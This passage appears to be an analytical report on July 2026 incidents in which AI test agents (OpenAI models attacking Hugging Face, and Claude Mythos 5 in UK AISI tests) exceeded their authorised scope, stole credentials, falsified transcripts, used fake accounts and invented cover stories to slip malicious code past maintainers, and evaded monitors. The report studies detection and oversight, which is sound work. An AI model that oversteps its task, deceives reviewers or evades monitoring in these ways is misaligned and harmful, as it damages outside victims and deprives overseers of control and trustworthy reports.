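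In Stech and Elsässer's terms, a compromised store was a local explanation, and repairing it was a reasonable response. The global explanation was that agents in separate runs were working together and would look for another way out. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board in the rebuilt store.

### A package store with few ordinary entries

The agents on the new board were not hiding among ordinary users. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, including about 1.2 million that were messages or pieces of files. In a sample of the other entries, more than 90% related to cheating on hacking tasks, and METR's impression was that fewer than 5% came from legitimate use.

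In the backup example, the monitor had to find an extra 1 GB in a nightly total of 40 GB. In this intrusion, suspicious entries outnumbered ordinary ones by roughly 20 to 1, so anyone who opened the listing could have noticed them. The ratio is uncertain because an AI model chose the sample and the entries run until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, but even a large error would leave ordinary entries in the minority.

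An automatically trained baseline might have missed the agents' notes, because they began on 12 May and a 30-day baseline ending with the outage would have contained no period without them. The rebuild on 6 July was a better starting point, since the new store was empty and its purpose was clear. A rule that every new entry must correspond to a real package would have needed no historical data.

OpenAI later found that the trouble was concentrated in tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. They accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An operator with little time could therefore start by reading the runs on tasks that no model has solved.

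### What the agents tried to disguise

Most of the deception METR found was aimed at an automatic scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified command results, although all the cases METR noticed were small and obvious tests.

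In a discussion of training, OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with false results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, though the statement may cover only training and not the July tests.

The agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks at both companies, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human attention. The clearest signs were at Hugging Face. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private code repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics, and another described a malicious file as a metadata test. A third chose a stolen login because the account looked well established and seemed more likely to get access to a dataset.

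These labels were cover stories, and a reviewer could have tested them by asking who had requested the diagnostics. The agents used no comparable cover story on the message board, where they wrote in clipped but readable English and openly discussed stolen passwords and ways to cheat.

Some of the agents' traffic looked ordinary because they sent commands and results through well-known public websites, including Hugging Face itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out that such traffic does not trigger alarms based on a website's reputation. There is no sign that the agents wanted this traffic to look ordinary. According to METR and OpenAI, they adopted outside services largely because other routes were blocked or too limited. For a monitor that checks only the website's name, the likelihood ratio is the same whether or not the resemblance is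 deliberate.

The evidence therefore points mainly to inattention at OpenAI, and to a mixture of disguise and unexamined activity at Hugging Face. METR may have undercounted the disguises, because it could not read all the transcripts itself and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search them. Sol's first summary of the mislabelled code change did not make clear that the label was deceptive.

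### Why the dates differ

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline dated 27 July, which covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July.

The earlier start includes two days of preparation outside Hugging Face. The agents first took over another company's test environment on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. By noze's count, they took 4,914 of the recorded actions on 9 and 10 July. A Hugging Face server first returned confidential data to them at 04:38 on 11 July. The last recorded action came just under 58 hours later, which fits the "two and a half days inside our infrastructure" in the extracts skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

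### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts to separate real problems from daily noise. The company found the intrusion by connecting several alerts, none of which revealed it alone.

According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their severity in time. This is compatible with the earlier account if the alerts were eventually connected, but too late to prevent most of the damage. Elastic, a security company, says its existing detection rules look for the kinds of behaviour involved. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it fits the view that Hugging Face had enough alerts and was slow to combine them.

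The timing probably made detection harder. The agents entered on a Saturday and took 7,677 actions that day, 44% of the total. METR reports that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on Sunday, for reasons it could not establish. Activity had therefore already fallen when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday, so the lockout was only part of the reason the attack ended.

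Most of the agents' actions failed, and Hugging Face describes the successful path as hidden in the noise of the failed ones. But many failures together can be strong evidence of an intruder. Suppose a failed request is 1% more likely to come from an intruder than from a customer with a faulty program. One failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which is very weak evidence, but 1,000 independent failures have a combined ratio of about 21,000. Real failures are not independent, since one faulty program can repeat the same error all day. The monitor must also link failures on different systems to the same intruder, which is harder when the agents work from many short-lived environments, as these did.

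### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside environment the agents had used as a base. It matched these logs with its own records, and AI models grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, rebuilt the order of events, and listed the passwords and keys the agents had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

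Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the logs because the stolen data and attack commands looked like part of an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and this also kept the stolen passwords in-house. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded much of their data. Decoding that data revealed the rest.

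Few victims recover so much of an intruder's own log, so other companies are unlikely to get as complete a picture. AI analysts can also make mistakes. In METR's investigation, one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. Hugging Face could at least check its reconstruction against records from its own servers.

The notice of 16 July mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", which would suggest a deliberate disguise. The later timeline instead emphasises the many attempts that failed, and some of the supposed decoys may have been among them.

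### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. The notice suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely available model without restrictions. It did not mention the actual explanation, that a developer was testing its own models, though it said the software looked like a security research tool.

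METR found that on 10 July Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. This was another clue, but a weak one on its own, because websites routinely block bots and OpenAI was a customer.

OpenAI had far more information, including the agents' stored reasoning, in which many of them acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the notice. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

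Two days later, an alert about the package store's accounts led OpenAI to investigate its agents again. On 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and an outside account the agents had used for storage.

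More than one intruder can obtain the same leaked password, so the first match alone did not prove a connection, but the three matches together were unlikely to be a coincidence. Each company held half of the evidence, and a shared list of suspicious accounts and network names might have revealed the link on 16 July.

### The delay before OpenAI's announcement

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came five days after the notice. OpenAI says it had no evidence of a link until 20 July, the day before the announcement. OpenAI's report also dates its first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, correcting the 16 July date in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

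Journalists also criticised how little OpenAI initially disclosed. Forlini's (2026) article was headlined *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's full technical report followed about four weeks later.

The two weeks before the break-in matter more than the five days, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the tests between the port-sweep alert of 27 June and the first theft of data on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

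### Monitoring changes at both companies

Hugging Face says a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also advises other companies to choose and test an AI model for investigating break-ins before they need one.

OpenAI is extending the same basic monitoring to all its research environments and adding sensors on individual machines. It is also planting tripwires, which are decoys that an agent has no reason to touch while doing honest work. Touching one can therefore have a very high likelihood ratio for misbehavior, even when the task involves hacking.

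Another change is to monitor the models' written reasoning during training and testing. OpenAI had already done this for its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research runs. The company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI built the monitor after learning what had happened.

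OpenAI has also changed what responders do when they are unsure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If the teams it pages cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the run. On 27 June, responders were unsure and let the run continue. The new rule follows the same reasoning as Israel's mobilisation decision in 1973, since pausing a test does little harm compared with a break-in.

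The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. If both 30-minute deadlines had applied, OpenAI would have paused the tests by 13:03. Instead, the tests were still running at 14:43, when the agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for the new monitor. According to METR, the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly rated 1% of 20,000 harmless runs as severe, staff would receive 200 urgent alerts, each with a 30-minute deadline.

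## The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

A week after OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, discovered that agents in its own hacking tests had been targeting outsiders. In each test, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

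AISI had given the agents internet access to let them download tools, so they did not have to break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). That is about 2,000 times the rate of one run in 10,000 suggested by OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time.

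### A crash fix that carried malware

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, so it looked for another way in. It wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through an open-source project called myNetwork, whose developer had no connection to the test. It sent the project malicious code as a *pull request*, the usual way for volunteers to propose a change on the code-hosting site GitHub. The request was titled "Fix crash by adding fallback" (AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison, 2026).

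Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of the project it was targeting, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. The whole attempt took 34.5 hours, whereas the people who backdoored XZ Utils spent about two years earning its maintainers' trust.

The cover story was that a volunteer had fixed a bug. A fix for a crash should change the code that crashes, and it doesn't need to install another program. Anyone who could read the code could check this without knowing who sent it.

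### Tor traffic from a test machine

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

The Tor traffic stood out because a machine running an authorised test has no obvious need to hide its location, though it may well need to download hacking tools or attack the simulated network. Suppose that half of the runs that go out of bounds use Tor, compared with one in 200 honest runs. An alert triggered by Tor use would then have a likelihood ratio of 100. With 10 harmful runs in 122, the alert would raise the probability that a run is harmful from 8% to 90%, but with one harmful run in 10,000,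 it would raise that probability to only 1%.

A connection to GitHub would have been much weaker evidence, because agents can have good reasons to download tools from there. According to AISI, the agent used Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions. The alert therefore came from a side effect of the attack, like the extra processor time in the XZ Utils case.

It also came about three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent in the most serious case kept attacking until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. If so, AISI's shutdown ended other runs but not that one, and only the people it targeted had prevented the attack from succeeding.

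### A student's test of the code

One of those people was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he warned the maintainer that the pull request contained a dropper, a program that installs malware. Two GitHub accounts argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

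Running the code was an active probe, and its result did not depend on how reasonable the two accounts sounded. It was safe only because the code was run in isolation. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent briefly controlled a container (a walled-off part of a computer) in which a GitHub user ran code from another of its posts. The agent searched for login details but found none.

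The two detections relied on different evidence. AISI's monitor flagged network traffic without any information about the pull request, while Demir could read the code but did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. GitHub had also suspended one of the agent's accounts for creating malicious repositories (collections of code). Chaos Labs counted 145 repositories that Mythos 5 created in a separate run, although retrieving data from a simulated network does not require publishing any.

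Outsiders could have warned AISI before its own alert, but only if they had known whose agents these were. If the accounts had named the organisation responsible for them, Demir and GitHub would have had someone to contact. An agent that invents identities would not disclose this, so the operator would have to provide it in a way the agent could not change.

### A cover story revised after a challenge

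After Demir's warning, the agent altered the code in its pull request and kept urging the maintainer to accept it. It wrote, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It also claimed the malicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The second account said it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked it for its "independent verification".

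The denial and the story about an accident are compatible only if the denial refers to the altered code. A reader who arrived late and saw only that version might have believed both. Someone who invents an explanation after being challenged can make it fit everything the challenger has mentioned, so that fit is weak evidence that the explanation is true. Investigators have to check it against records that its author cannot change.

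| The agent's claim | What a late reader might see | What preserved records could show |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request downloads and runs nothing | The altered code | The first version, with the malware |
| The malware was an accidental leftover | An apparent correction | A later attempt to put the malware back |
| Another user had checked the code | Two accounts that agree | AISI's logs, in which one agent wrote both comments |

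Anyone who saved the first version could compare it with the later one. Git, the version-control software that GitHub uses, also labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an altered version gets a different code. A maintainer who suspects a contribution should therefore save a copy before questioning the contributor.

Rewriting a change after criticism is weak evidence of deception on its own, because honest contributors often do it too. If 30% of honest contributors and 90% of attackers do it, the likelihood ratio is only 3. Trying to put the malware back is much stronger evidence. If one in 1,000 honest contributors restores removed code by mistake and half of attackers try to restore it, the ratio is 500.

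The second account's support should have counted for little. Suppose an independent reviewer approves 80% of harmless changes and 10% of malicious ones. An approval then divides the odds that a change is malicious by 8. But if the contributor controls the reviewer, the approval will come whatever the code contains, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Demir could not see the agent's written reasoning, in which it planned for the second comment to look like independent feedback, but he could have asked what either account had done before this dispute. A new account with no other work would not prove deception, but its support would be weak evidence that the code was safe.

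### A malicious package on PyPI

Mythos 5 had already uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during one of Anthropic's own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the agent used login details stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic did not yet know that its agent was responsible. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs that might have had internet access. By the next day it had found the PyPI case and two other incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed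 the activity.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Unlike PyPI and Demir, AISI and Anthropic had the agent's written reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning can still miss an attack. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic tested new monitors that review an agent's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI case because, based on the reasoning, they classified it as causing no real harm. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

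Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the agent had been during the attack. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the same model to interpret, but the agent's accumulated reasoning made it less likely to do so correctly. A monitor could judge what happened first and read the agent's explanation afterwards.

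In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted its malicious code. In long runs, the agent relies on a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

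When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person. A monitor could look for this kind of mismatch between what an agent says and what it does by asking about an action before the agent takes it. But Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it usually answered correctly, so asking it during the original incident might well have produced a wrong answer. Most of the other models tested consistently recognised the harm, which suggests using a different model as the judge. The wording of the question also matters, because every model gave some invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated when asked whether he was real.

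Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason. The most common one from Mythos 5, given in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human developers who use Claude often have such a file, so Järviniemi and colleagues' reasoning implies that it is about as likely to appear in a real maintainer's project as in a simulated one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

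All of these errors favoured continuing the attack. Careless mistakes should sometimes have favoured stopping, so the one-sided pattern supports the researchers' view that the agent was reasoning towards a conclusion that let it finish its task. A monitor could check for the same pattern, but it would need many examples, because a single bad argument looks the same whether it comes from bias or carelessness.

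Searching for admissions of harm would work less well. Across the models the researchers analysed, the agent explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacks. A monitor that relied on finding such passages would miss the other 43% to 89%.

The researchers also tested how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. These figures are a poor estimate of how often models would do this in ordinary work, because all the scenarios were hacking challenges and the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Better training and better recognition of the test may each explain part of the drop.

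### Searching older transcripts

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, with close to four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 400 transcripts for people to read, or 40,000 messages if it judged each message separately.

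Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

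That result is more reassuring than finding nothing would have been. The four known incidents served as a small test of the method, and one of them was the PyPI case, in which the agent's reasoning had misled other monitors. But four cases are too few to show a high detection rate, since a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

### What the Tor alert missed

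The AISI case is weak evidence that network monitoring can catch disguised actions. The alert was about the conspicuous tool the agent used to reach GitHub, while the pull request itself raised no alarm at AISI. If GitHub had accepted the agent's ordinary connections, AISI might not have noticed the attack until somebody complained. The alert did lead staff to review all 122 runs, which revealed how widespread the problem was.

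The conditions also limit how far the case applies to other AI agents. AISI had given its agents a hacking task, open internet access and no cyber safeguards. It had neither told them to deceive people nor told them not to. The case therefore shows that an agent can invent and revise a cover story without instructions to do so, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

It also does not show that public review is dependable. AISI concedes that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. The two accounts almost changed Demir's mind, and many small projects have nobody like him reading their pull requests.

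AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and better test design. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

A live monitor could also check whether each action fits AISI's reason for granting internet access. Downloading a tool fits, but creating an account under a false name, emailing a stranger or submitting code to a public project does not, whether or not the traffic passes through Tor. In some runs an agent might legitimately need an account to obtain a tool, and staff could approve those cases individually.

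The monitor would still need a correct description of the task. In some of the July runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. A monitor that checked actions against the written instructions would have flagged all seven, even though AISI had designed the challenge to be solved that way.
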